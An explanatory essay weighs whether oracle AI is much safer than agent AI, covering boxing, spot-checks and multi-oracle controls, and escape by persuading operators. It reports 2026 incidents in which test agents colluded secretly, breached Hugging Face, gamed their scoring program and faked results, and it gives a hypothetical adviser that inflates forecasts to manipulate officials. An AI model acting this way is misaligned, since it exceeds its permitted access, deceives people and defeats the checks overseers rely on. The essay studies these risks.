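# Whether an oracle AI is much safer than an agent, and whether a small reduction in risk matters

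## What an oracle is and how it differs from an agent

An oracle AI is an AI system that only answers questions. It has no robot arms, bank account or access to other computers, so it can change the world only through people who read its answers and act on them. The idea comes from the study of existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Some researchers fear that an AI much more capable than people could cause such a catastrophe. A long-standing suggestion for avoiding this is to build systems that advise humans but do not act themselves. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined this suggestion at length and defined an oracle as an AI whose only actions are its answers.

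An agent chooses and carries out actions to bring about some outcome. A self-driving car is a narrow agent. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues write in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that the leading AI companies are working towards agents that plan and act by themselves across almost every task that people can do.

A third term, tool AI, comes from Holden Karnofsky, who in 2012 was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a charity that worked on AI risk, he used the term for software that works out and displays options but leaves every action to a person. His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings and look at another.

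### One request, three systems

Suppose a health ministry wants a plan to contain an outbreak of a new respiratory disease. An oracle prints a plan, perhaps with reasons, and stops. A tool AI works through many plans, estimates the deaths and costs under each, and displays the ranking with its assumptions, so an official who refuses to close schools can rule out that option and see which plan ranks next. An agent makes a plan and carries it out. It orders vaccine, books laboratory time, sends instructions to hospitals, reads the new case counts every morning, and changes the plan when they rise.

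Karnofsky wrote that a tool and an agent differ in one instruction. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed body of data. The tool then summarises that calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate effects and the next-best actions, while the agent executes the action. He thought that programmers could keep the calculation separate from the step that follows it in nearly all modern software. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, disagreed about whether that would hold for a very capable AI.

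To the ministry, an oracle and a tool look much the same, but a tool, as Karnofsky meant it, has no motive behind what it displays. An oracle is defined only by the limits on how it can affect the world, so it could have goals of its own and pursue them solely through the text it prints. Karnofsky complained that writers on the subject, including Armstrong and his co-authors, assumed that oracles had such goals and pictured an agent locked in a box. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later allowed for both kinds in his book *Superintelligence*, according to *Superintelligence 15*, a set of reading-group notes on the book.

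### What a system can do and what it aims at

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating two properties as one. One is what a system can do, which depends on its output channels, such as a text window, a web browser, a robot or a company's payment system. Bengio and colleagues call this the system's "affordances" and give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be highly intelligent but cannot act on anything.

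The other property is goal-directedness. A system is goal-directed if it chooses its outputs because of the outcomes it predicts they will cause. By this definition, Google Maps has no goal. It ranks routes by their consequences, but it shows the top route regardless of how the driver will respond. A version that displayed a false traffic jam to keep drivers off a crowded road would be goal-directed. Looser definitions cover too much. In *Superintelligence 16*, a discussion of Bostrom's pages on tool AI, one participant argued that even Google Maps has a goal, which is to arrange the pixels on a screen so that they show the shortest route. Another answered that if everything has a goal and goals are dangerous, then everything is dangerous, which is plainly false.

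Either property can occur without the other. With the epidemic as the example, the four combinations look like this:

| | Can only print text | Can also act in other ways |
|---|---|---|
| **Not goal-directed** | A program that estimates deaths under any plan the ministry types in | A program that sends test kits to every district whose case count passes a fixed line |
| **Goal-directed** | An adviser that words its forecasts so as to bring the case count down | A system that runs the whole response so as to bring the case count down |

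Karnofsky's tool AI belongs at the top left, and the agent at the bottom right. The top right is less familiar, though it includes many ordinary automated systems. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines a machine that reliably tidies a house by following a huge number of "if X, then Y" rules. Nothing in the machine searches for ways to make the house tidy, so there is no reason to expect it to find strange new ones. The reading-group notes give another example, an "autonomous tool" that reads scientific papers all day and writes accurate popular books about them.

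People tend to forget the bottom-left combination. A chess program that prints its moves is an example, because it selects moves that lead to winning and its only output is text. It is harmless because its goal concerns only the board. The ministry's adviser could be harmful. Suppose its developers rewarded it during training whenever case numbers fell after it gave advice, and officials act faster when a forecast frightens them. If its best estimate is 50,000 deaths, a forecast of 200,000 may lower the case count more than an honest one would. If so, a system that chooses its outputs for their effect on the case count will print 200,000. Even the goal of answering correctly is not obviously safe. The essayist Gwern points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that questions about the world become easier to answer if the world becomes simpler or easier to control, and that replies could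 nudge users towards easy questions.

An oracle, then, can sit anywhere in the left-hand column, and people who speak of "building an oracle" may mean removing a system's channels or removing its goals as a safety measure. Bengio and his co-authors hold that an AI needs channels, goals and intelligence together to threaten human control, so removing any one of them should prevent most such failures. Their own design, Scientist AI, is meant to have no goals and very narrow channels. A useful oracle can't do without channels entirely, because people have to read its answers, and, as they note, even a system in a sealed computer can affect the world through its human operators.

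People often confuse these distinctions with another one, whether the system waits for a person to ask. One participant in the *Superintelligence 16* discussion defined "tool" entirely by this property. Waiting gives people more oversight, since they choose the questions and can stop asking. But it doesn't affect how the system selects an answer, so an adviser that speaks only when asked could still produce the frightening forecast above.

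These differences are gradual. Grace describes a scale that starts with a thermostat, then a thermostat that also controls the windows, and ends with a system that upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees. The table shows the extreme cases, and most real systems fall between them.

### Where present systems belong

A large language model starts out as a predictor of text. It is trained to assign a higher probability to the next word in documents people have written, and this training doesn't depend on what happens in the world after the model produces a word. Bengio and his co-authors therefore count such a model as not goal-directed, which puts it at the top left. It can still write the lines of a scheming general, because predicting a text about schemers requires that. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty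 in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, distinguish honestly predicting what agents will do from being an agent that makes predictions in order to influence events. They also think it plausible that a model picks up human drives by imitating human writing, which makes its placement at the top left less certain.

To make a chat assistant, developers usually take such a predictor and train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate its answers and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The training now strengthens outputs according to an effect they have on the world, the reader's approval, and this pushes the model down the table towards goal-directedness. One would expect such a push to produce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they would like to hear. It is hard to say how far down the model goes. Pleasing a reader within one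 conversation is a small and short-lived goal compared with running a country's epidemic response, and an assistant with only a chat window stays in the left-hand column. Strictly speaking, it is an oracle, though perhaps a somewhat goal-directed one.

The same model becomes more like an agent when someone puts it in a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that feeds the model queries and turns its outputs into further steps or actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the result as a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on a task and then acts with the tools it has. Engineers call the system an agent because of this loop. By that standard, rule-based automation is an agent too, but in the debate about oracles the word also implies that the system has a goal.

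The code that supplies the goal can be very simple. In the experiments in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a control program resumes the model's conversation with a reminder of the goal and a suggestion to reread the description of its surroundings when needed. No human gives any advice. Bengio and his co-authors explained in 2025 that a scaffold can do something similar even with a pure text predictor. The code writes the goal into the prompt, the model produces what a person with that goal would probably have written next, and the code carries it out. The whole system then behaves in a goal-directed way, although the model was trained only to predict.

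"Oracle" and "agent" therefore describe whole systems, and the same model can be used in either. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that safety questionnaires give a model short, single, hypothetical scenarios, while an agent's scaffold gives it a much larger and more complex stream of inputs, so a model that answers well may not act well. The paper concedes that its evidence is preliminary and leaves the question open. Still, a model's good record as an adviser is at best indirect evidence of how it would behave with access to a browser and money.

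### Why goals cause concern

People worry about goal-directed systems because staying in operation and gaining resources are useful steps towards almost any final goal. Bengio and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, call such subgoals "near-universal" in goal-directed optimisation. If the only goal of the agent that runs the epidemic response is a low case count, it compares plans by the case count at the end of each. Plans in which somebody switches it off halfway will usually come out worse, because its work stops, so it favours plans that prevent this. It also favours plans that give it more money, more computers and more control over people's movements, because all of these help to reduce infections. The same reasoning applies if the goal is company profits or the length of a railway. The argument doesn't require malice or a fear of death, only that people hold the off switch and use the same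 resources.

Grace accepts the core of this argument but thinks it applies less widely. It works best for a system that always does whatever scores highest on one fixed measure. She observes that a person who wants everything to be red and a person who wants everything to be a cube could settle on red cubes, but they would become rivals as soon as energy ran short. A goal that is easy to satisfy, or that concerns only the near future, creates much less pressure to compete. A system can also tend towards some result without taking every opportunity to secure it, as her house-tidying machine does, and no physical system can maximise perfectly. Even with these qualifications, the argument describes a tendency that should grow stronger as systems become more capable and more consistent in pursuing their goals. The tendency also applies to an oracle with goals, except that the oracle has to act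 through its readers.

### The two questions

Comparing the risk from an oracle with the risk from an agent makes sense only if the two systems have similar abilities. A thermostat is safer than a superhuman adviser, but that is because it is far less capable. Risk here means the probability of an existential catastrophe. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous, which is consistent with almost any difference in risk between the two.

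Whether a gap of that size matters depends on what we value and what else is likely to happen, so knowing how large the gap is does not settle the question. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% with superhuman agents and 29% with equally capable oracles would call the gap small, but might still say it matters a lot, because removing one percentage point of the risk of losing everyone is worth great effort. Another person may think oracles are vastly safer but see little point in building one, because they expect somebody else to build the agent anyway. The objection that a superhuman oracle would probably be fatal too is about how much safety the design provides, and a separate argument is needed to show whether that amount is worth having.

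## The case that an oracle is much safer

The simplest argument for oracles is that giving one a web browser, a bank account and a robot turns it into an agent that can still print every answer it could before, but can now do other things too. The agent can therefore cause any harm that the oracle could. Armstrong (2013), who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and was the lead author of *Thinking Inside the Box*, claimed in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* that oracles are "strictly safer" than AIs that are free to act. His paper doesn't spell out this argument, but the argument is the most natural way to defend the word "strictly".

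### What "strictly safer" assumes

The argument works only if the two systems differ only in their channels, and in practice they may differ in other ways. An agent can look up a fact or run a test, while an oracle has to work out its answer from what it already has. Developers might therefore have to make an oracle more intelligent than an agent to get equally good results, and the argument doesn't cover a more intelligent oracle.

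The case also depends on people trusting the oracle no more than they would trust the agent. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent carries a 10% risk of catastrophe if nobody monitors it and a 5% risk if somebody does, and that the same system used as an oracle carries risks of 8% and 4%. The oracle is safer under either policy. But if a company would monitor the agent and leaves the oracle unmonitored because it assumes oracles are safe, choosing the oracle raises its risk from 5% to 8%.

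Restricting what a system can do can also make it more likely to do harm with the options it has left. The ministry's adviser printed a frightening forecast to bring the case count down because misleading people was its only way to pursue that goal. If it could have ordered vaccine itself, it might have printed an accurate forecast. This exception probably matters little for existential catastrophes, since a system whose goals conflict with human survival would usually do more damage with more options.

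Let p be the probability that the system causes a catastrophe through its answers alone, and e the probability that it causes one only if it has other channels as well. If the assumptions hold, the oracle's risk is p and the agent's is p + e, so the difference in risk is e. The argument shows that e is greater than zero as long as there is some chance of a catastrophe that needs the other channels, but it gives no estimate of e. If the agent's risk is 30%, e could be 29 percentage points or a hundredth of a point. The difference would be small if a very capable system could usually talk its operators into connecting it to a network, because the oracle could then use most of the agent's routes to catastrophe too.

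### Boxes, rules and checks

Armstrong had practical reasons for thinking that an oracle is much safer than an agent. An AI on a sealed computer with no manufacturing equipment can escape only by persuading or tricking people, and he considered ruling out physical escape a definite achievement.

He also argued that a safe oracle is much easier to specify than a safe agent. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to have their own values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. He compared the two tasks by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest complete description of something. Human values need a very long description and the rule for an oracle a much shorter one, so by this measure a safe agent is many orders of magnitude harder to make.

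Armstrong warned readers not to take that measure too literally, because a rule that is short in English can be very hard to write in code. For example, a programmer who wants the oracle to "stay in the box" has to define "the oracle" to include copies and near-copies of it, and define "staying in" so that waste heat may leave the box but a laser beam may not. The paper also concedes that designing a safe goal for an oracle is not much simpler than designing one for an agent, and that anyone who managed the first could probably manage the second. This removes much of the advantage for any oracle that has goals.

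His better point is that a box makes further checks possible. Operators can limit the oracle to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", which slows down any attempt to persuade them. They can erase its memory after each run, which prevents some kinds of long-term plan. They can put the same question to several differently built oracles that cannot communicate, so that a lie succeeds only if all of them happen to tell the same one. They can also check a random sample of answers, if they choose the sample after the oracle has answered so that it cannot tell which ones they will test.

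If 1,000 randomly chosen answers all prove correct, the operators can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of the oracle's answers are wrong, because a system with that error rate would pass the test only about 5% of the time (0.997 to the power of 1,000 is roughly 0.05). Such a result is good evidence about the oracle's average quality, but it protects much less well against a single ruinous answer, since a ministry that asks 100,000 questions could still receive nearly 300 wrong ones. An agent is harder to check in this way, because its actions take effect while the checkers are still at work. Even so, Armstrong called his review of the possible controls "a generally discouraging exercise", and he thought physical confinement alone would not make an oracle safe.

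### No goals, no motive

All of these arguments allow for an oracle with goals of its own, but the case for a much larger difference in safety between oracles and agents depends on the oracle having no goals.

The agent running the ministry's epidemic response avoids being switched off because its work would stop. For the same reason, it might lie to officials about its plan or copy itself to another computer. These behaviours come from comparing outcomes and choosing the better one. A program that only estimates deaths under each plan doesn't make that choice. Its estimate stays the same whether or not somebody will switch it off tomorrow, so it has no reason to deceive anyone, spread to other machines or resist shutdown.

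A participant in an online discussion of the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues argued that a powerful agent is worrying because it selects its outputs to bring about an outcome even if people try to prevent it, so its outputs have to depend on how people will respond. An oracle selects its answers by a standard such as truth, which does not depend on the response. An agent chooses the output a that maximises E[U | a, r], where U measures how well the outcome meets its goal and r is the way people will respond. An oracle that receives question X reports P(Y | X), the probability that Y is the answer, which does not include r. The participant set aside one exception, the self-fulfilling prediction, where announcing the prediction changes the probability of what it predicts.

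This difference could make an oracle much safer than an agent, because it is much easier to guard against accidents than against an opponent. If three independent checks each miss one random error in a hundred, all three will miss the same error only one time in a million. That calculation fails if the system searches for a plan that all three checks will miss, and a more capable system will search better. An oracle without goals can still be badly wrong, but it doesn't look for the errors that its operators are least likely to catch.

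Bengio and colleagues hold that understanding is "intrinsically safer than acting". They argue that having a goal involves an arbitrary choice between that goal and its opposite, and that a system needs some lasting memory of the choice to pursue it. Prediction requires neither the choice nor the memory. A question has one correct probability given the evidence, so a perfectly trained predictor would have no freedom to pick an answer for its effects. They also expect extra computing power to bring their Scientist AI closer to the correct probability, whereas it would help an agent find loopholes in its instructions and do more damage once it escaped control. If they are right, the oracle's safety advantage grows as AI becomes more capable, which is when the risk of catastrophe is highest.

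Critics in the same discussion thought that the paper draws too sharp a line between agents and other systems. One pointed out that a program that grades chess moves becomes a chess player, without any change to the program, once somebody plays the moves it grades highest. The same critic doubted that a very capable predictor would lack freedom, since several models of the world may fit the data equally well and the system has to fill in the details somehow. Another worried that some of the safety advantage disappears if developers need more computing power to reach a given ability without training an agent, and if more computing power makes agency more likely to emerge.

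The defender of oracles answered by placing systems on a scale according to how much their training rewards long-term outcomes. At the top is a system that takes many actions every second for several years and is trained on a company's share price. Today's language models are much lower, because reinforcement learning rewards them for outcomes over much shorter periods. At the bottom are systems whose training depends only on their outputs, regardless of what those outputs cause. The defender accepted that a dangerous agent might still emerge at the bottom by accident, but couldn't see why this would be as likely there as at the top. This seems right, and the critic agreed that moving down the scale probably helps. They disagreed about how much it helps, especially for superhuman systems.

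How much safer an oracle is depends heavily on whether training gives it hidden goals. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, an oracle with hidden goals 25%, and an oracle without goals 1%. If there is a 10% chance that training produces hidden goals, the oracle's overall risk is 0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 1%, or 3.4%, about a ninth of the agent's. If the chance is 80%, the oracle's risk rises to 20.2%, about two-thirds of the agent's. Two people can therefore accept the whole argument about motives and still disagree widely about the gap, because they disagree about how often training on prediction alone avoids producing goals.

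### Byrnes's defence of oracle research

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, put that disagreement aside. He assumed that people had learned to build very capable oracles that give honest answers and don't manipulate anyone, and he asked whether such oracles would be useful. He was replying to an objection he attributed to Gwern, that agents can do more than oracles and do it faster, so somebody will always have a reason to build them, and that it would be very hard to get the whole world to agree not to.

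Byrnes replied that every safe design has this problem. An agent that avoids large effects on the world will achieve less than one without that restriction, so there will always be a more powerful and less safe system to build. People will have to agree to stop at some point, and he thought they might as well stop at oracles, which could already help them develop new technology and think more clearly about their decisions. If the first oracles were too weak, people could ask them how to build better ones, or how to build a safe agent, and make the changes by hand.

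He also thought such an agreement would be easier to keep if it allowed only oracles. A rogue employee at a company with a cautious agent might only have to delete the code that makes it ask for permission. At a company with an oracle, the employee would first have to turn it into an agent. Byrnes admitted that this barrier was "probably not that high", and an employee could easily get past it with a scaffold of the kind Bengio and colleagues describe. The strength of the barrier therefore depends heavily on who can send the oracle unlimited questions.

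Byrnes also argued that a rule allowing a general AI to do nothing except put pixels on a screen would be easier to enforce than the alternatives. The rule is simple, and outside auditors would have at least a chance of verifying compliance. A rule that agents must have a "low impact" would lead to endless arguments about how low is low enough. One reader objected that a person can remain technically in charge without making much difference, for example by approving whatever the AI recommends. The pixel rule would not prevent that, but auditors would still know what to look for, and Byrnes's claim was only about enforcement.

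Another reader thought that building an oracle that isn't secretly an agent would be as hard as any other problem in AI safety. Byrnes answered that his post had assumed this problem was solved. He suspected, without much confidence, that some ways of making oracles safe would not work for agents. In 2022 he added a note that the post contained some errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

### The agent incidents of 2026

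In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a very difficult cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Roughly 1,200 of them found one another through a secret message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised themselves into a hierarchy. About 700 joined the attack, which no person had told them to carry out. OpenAI's technical report, as described in Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, found that they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines.

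Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' behaviour for METR, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which had defined the period they were to cover. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents developed a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. According to the Axios account, the agent that had set up the message board was running out of computing budget, so it passed its accumulated work to a successor with more. This behaviour closely fits the theory of useful subgoals.

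For the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests, according to a company statement that Das and Aryan quote in *OpenAI's rogue AI agent signals new phase in cybersecurity risks*. The breach therefore shows what such agents can do under pressure, but it gives little evidence of how often the versions sold to the public would behave this way.

OpenAI then searched its records for similar cases. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reported that by early October the company had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents and was still analysing about 50 petabytes of data. OpenAI still considered the Hugging Face case the most severe. One of OpenAI's agents had also reached non-public files in Australia's Medicare statistics database, according to *The Tireless Threat*, a blog post about the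 disclosures. Google, Meta and Anthropic also reported incidents, which Tom's Guide traces to test environments mistakenly left connected to the internet.

Yeni Şafak's *India's cybersecurity agency says AI agents breached its computer systems* reports that on 15 October the agency disclosed that developers' agents had entered the systems of Indian organisations, none of which had noticed. On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over at least 80 alleged incidents, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR had separately documented 44 incidents, though that figure includes agents that faked their results. These counts shouldn't be added together, because they overlap and measure different things. Most also leave out how many agents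 behaved properly, so they don't give a rate of incidents.

The breaches all required the ability to act on other computers, which an oracle lacks. This supports the argument about channels, and the accidents at Google, Meta and Anthropic strengthen it. A test environment lets an agent run code and relies on a barrier to contain the effects, so one wrong connection can expose real companies. Nothing executes what an oracle prints, so there are fewer settings to get wrong.

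These cases give less support to the argument about motives. The companies did not run the same test on a predictor without goals, so nobody knows how one would have behaved. If OpenAI had taken away its agents' tools, it would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but the models would presumably have kept whatever tendency led them to cheat for a high score. They would have become oracles of the kind at the bottom left of the earlier table, which have goals but can pursue them only through text.

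To estimate the gap from incidents, researchers would also need to know how much harm equally capable systems do through their answers, and to search for that harm just as hard. It is difficult to count. In one case at Meta, an engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its reply on an internal forum without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers had access to sensitive company and user data that they weren't supposed to see. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* called this the work of a rogue agent. Meta's spokesperson said that the agent had only answered a question, and that the employee should have checked the answer before acting on it. By that reasoning, harm from an oracle's bad answer would nearly always be recorded as human error.

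## The case that an oracle is only slightly safer

People who think an oracle is only slightly safer than an agent accept that it has fewer ways to do harm, but they believe most of the danger comes from building a very capable system at all, whether or not it can act on its own answers. In the notation above, they expect p, the risk from answers alone, to be large and e, the extra risk from other channels, to be small. Yudkowsky made an early version of this case in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). The title refers to "Friendly AI", his term for an AI that reliably cares about what people care about.

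### Whether answering takes goals

Yudkowsky argued that an AI that only answered questions would still need goals in order to decide how to think, contrary to people who said it would need none. Almost none of the possible ways to fill a computer's memory produce good answers to hard questions, so a system that does produce them has to choose which information to gather, which methods to use and which of the possible replies to give. Yudkowsky also assumed that it would reach superhuman ability by rewriting its own code, which would require it to choose among possible changes to itself. On his account, all of these become subgoals of answering questions.

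He thought people overlook this because answering feels effortless. Someone asked "What time is it?" says "7:30" without noticing any desire, although the reply depended on a highly developed brain and a well-made watch.

If the health ministry asks when its outbreak will peak, an oracle must choose whether to use computing time on school holidays, air travel or mutations of the virus. Such choices are harmless, but the worry is that a system searching hard for better answers will find ways to act outside the computer. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and a major donor to the charity that Karnofsky later criticised, gave an extreme example in which an oracle might turn the entire planet into computing hardware to produce or test an answer. Karnofsky answered that he had in mind a program that runs a fixed calculation on its existing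 hardware and reports the result. Such a program would never decide whether to get more hardware.

Yudkowsky's argument shows that something must have optimised a capable oracle very heavily, but not that the oracle is goal-directed in the sense used here, of choosing outputs for the outcomes they will cause. His own example of a watch counts against inferring goal-directedness from heavy optimisation. Watchmakers work hard to make a watch answer a question accurately, but the watch doesn't choose the time it displays for its effect on the wearer. Yudkowsky expected this objection and wrote that people could quibble about terminology, but the optimisation still had to be there and had to be very powerful. That is true, but a search through possible proofs can be powerful and still cover only proofs. It becomes dangerous if it starts to include ways of changing the world to make questions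 easier, and whether training produces such searches is a separate and partly empirical question.

### Writing the rule down

*Dreams of Friendliness* also examines the instruction to do nothing except answer. Yudkowsky imagines someone giving the AI a goal that assigns a score of minus infinity to any effect on the world other than talking to its programmers. But a running computer always has other effects. Electrons move, a hard disk spins, and the disk's gravity shifts objects outside the room by distances smaller than an atom. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small disturbances can grow into large ones. Every option therefore scores minus infinity, so the goal gives the AI no reason to prefer one to another.

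Yudkowsky called this a silly suggestion, though he had heard people make it. The obvious repair is to count only the effects that matter, but the programmer then has to define which effects those are, as well as what counts as a question, who counts as a programmer and what the programmers meant. Armstrong met the same difficulty with his waste heat and laser beams. Yudkowsky claimed that making an oracle work as its designers imagine requires solving much of the problem they had hoped to avoid, though he added, "I'm not saying that you couldn't build an Oracle".

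He also saw a disadvantage in oracles. A Friendly AI that acted in the world would foresee the consequences of its actions and avoid those people would regret. An oracle that doesn't care about consequences leaves that job to its users, who would be using powers that no human could have invented.

A reader asked Yudkowsky whether it would be worth making the first Friendly AI an oracle, or whether that would add only "another two bits of safety" to the 50 the theory had already supplied. Yudkowsky answered that Bostrom thought the idea might be important, so every year or so he reconsidered how much safety it would add. He said the proper name was "Friendly Oracle AI", because the designers would still have to do all the theoretical work.

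If each bit halves the risk, two bits cut it to a quarter, which is a large relative reduction. The reader called it small because 50 bits would already have brought the risk below one in a thousand trillion. So one can think an oracle adds little because good theory has removed nearly all the danger, or because nothing has removed it and an oracle won't either. The second view became more common in later arguments about oracles, and the rest of this case depends on it.

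### The dispute over tool AI

In his 2012 critique, Karnofsky complained that the charity had neglected tool AI. He had earlier sketched such a program for Tallinn in a few lines of code. It goes through every possible action and reports the action a that maximises U(f(a, D)), where D is the data, f predicts outcomes and U measures how well those outcomes fit the user's request.

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Yudkowsky objected that the sketch left the hard parts unexplained. The designer has to write a U that captures what the user wants, an f that predicts the world, a method of searching through actions and a way of explaining the result. An agent needs nearly all the same parts. He therefore thought building a safe planner would take almost the same team with the same skills. He compared Karnofsky's distinction to supposing that an analyst who improves sales for an orange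 company couldn't do the same for a banana company.

The search method matters because no computer can check every possible action. Google Maps doesn't check every route, and route-finding programs often use shortcuts that find a route close to the best one. The plan a tool displays therefore depends on its shortcuts as well as on the user's request. Harder problems need more inventive shortcuts. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution to a Rubik's Cube, but Yudkowsky noted that researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A planner that improved on that work would have to do original computer science and write its own programs. It would then have much of the ability that makes people fear agents, even if it only displayed its plans.

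Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check those plans. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but the full justification for the move was a tree of billions of possible continuations. An oracle might recommend a DNA sequence because it codes for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could confirm by reasoning alone that the protein would fold into the predicted shape. He probably overstated the difficulty, since a laboratory could make the protein, examine its shape and test it on cells. Such tests would catch many bad answers, but they work less well for plans that take decades or can't be tried on a small scale.

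If the designers respond by requiring plans that the user can understand, the program also needs a standard for choosing explanations, and Yudkowsky argued that the simple standards all fail. If it picks explanations that lead to good outcomes, it may say something false because believing it will make the user do something useful. If it picks explanations that make users happy, it may try to persuade them to take drugs. In a third example, which he took from a reader's comment, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program predicts that the patient will commit suicide if told that death is certain and close, so it gives that answer, which the suicide makes accurate and which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

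### Rejoinders

Critics in the comments objected to that example because, if the program counts the patient's death as getting rid of the disease, it is wrong by its own standard to call the disease incurable. A defender answered that the reply could still be technically correct and cheap, which are standards a careless designer might choose. The critics were right that the example is badly built, but fixing it wouldn't make good standards any easier to write.

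A better rejoinder was that a tool needn't optimise its explanation. It can choose the answer by one standard and display it by a fixed method, as Google Maps draws every route in the same way. One commenter turned this into a definition of a tool as, in effect, a program that may model the world but may not be goal-directed. Such a program can't choose the alarming reply to the patient for its effect. Another commenter thought somebody would have to program the dangerous behaviour on purpose.

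This is the best answer to Yudkowsky in the thread, because it identifies a step that his argument needs and Karnofsky's design leaves out. But one participant pointed out that a general predictor might learn to take its own answers into account by default, since they are ordinary events in the world and it has plenty of data about them. The commenter who had relied on separate standards for the answer and its display conceded that the argument became less certain as it became more specific.

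The two sides also argued about AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an ideal agent that maximises its reward. Yudkowsky wrote that AIXI would kill its users and take over its reward button. A commenter on his side said that AIXI connected only to a monitor would be a tool, so a tool could be just as deadly. The reply was that this system would still be an agent, because it would choose what to display in order to maximise its reward. In the terms used here, it would be an oracle with goals. Much of the 2012 dispute arose because Yudkowsky's warnings apply most strongly to that kind of oracle, while Karnofsky was describing one without goals.

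Others thought that Yudkowsky had chosen an extreme kind of tool and ignored the rest. Google Maps, for example, doesn't manipulate anybody, and automated theorem provers have found results that people had not, without rewriting their own code. One commenter suggested combining many narrow programs, with another program to choose which one handles each question. These are good reasons to build narrow tools, but they are weak evidence about a system as capable as a superhuman agent, and a comparison between an oracle and an agent is only fair if the two are equally capable.

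A commenter defending Yudkowsky's reply said that an advanced tool going wrong would be mostly indistinguishable from an advanced agent going wrong, because the underlying mathematics would be wrong in both. The commenter did not completely deny a difference in safety. But even if the two designs are equally hard to get right, the difference in safety could be large. A bridge and a garden shed could be equally hard to design, and the bridge would still kill more people if it fell. Another participant made a similar point, that a program with a tendency towards self-fulfilling predictions is a very different problem from one that escapes onto the internet and ruthlessly pursues a goal. To show that the gap is small, Yudkowsky's side needs to show that a tool's failures would usually be fatal too.

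### "Marginally safer"

A later exchange put numbers on the pessimistic view. It took place in the comments on *Competitive safety via gradated curricula*, a post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo in his series *Shaping safer goals*, whose proposals he called speculative brainstorming. The post discussed four ways to train an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Ngo ranked them from what he thought was the safest and most difficult to the easiest and most dangerous: training a language model to answer questions, training an agent on limited tasks such as games, training an agent on general tasks in large simulations, and training agents to compete with one another. He proposed starting with competition and moving towards question-answering as the system became more capable, on the theory that the safer methods are hard mainly at the start.

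One commenter doubted that the question-answering system would be particularly safe. If it is harder to get working, it seems safer partly because a system that does nothing is harmless. A system that can answer "How do I get from here to the bank?" needs a map and a way to find paths. One that can write a good advertising slogan needs a model of human psychology and some ability to work towards long-term aims such as profit.

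The commenter considered a system trained only to imitate people, which might stay at a human level and so not be very dangerous. But it could learn a general problem-solver together with an estimate of how well a person would do on each task. Suppose people can apply 10 units of problem-solving power to most tasks but only 2 to a task they are unusually bad at. A system trained on their answers might apply 10 to that task too, and so do better than any human. The commenter compared such designs to contraptions with several lumps of enriched uranium inside, which may run without an accident but contain everything needed for one.

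A second person agreed and accepted Ngo's ranking, saying that oracles did seem "marginally safer than agents" and that more restrictions should generally be safer than fewer. But they thought the extra safety mattered little next to the total risk. Using illustrative figures, they compared the choice to picking among options that were 99.6%, 99.7%, 99.8% and 99.9% likely to end in disaster. They would take the option with a 0.4% chance of success, but would much rather do something radically different that was orders of magnitude safer.

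This comment makes two claims, one about the size of the reduction in risk and one about its importance. The commenter illustrates the first with invented figures that put the safest and most dangerous options only 0.3 percentage points apart, although a different measure would make the gap look larger. Invented figures aren't evidence that the gap is small, and the only argument for that in the exchange is the earlier comment about uranium. The second claim is the commenter's preference for a radically safer option. That is a reason to look for such an option, but not to choose 99.9% over 99.6% if the search fails, and the commenter didn't suggest doing so.

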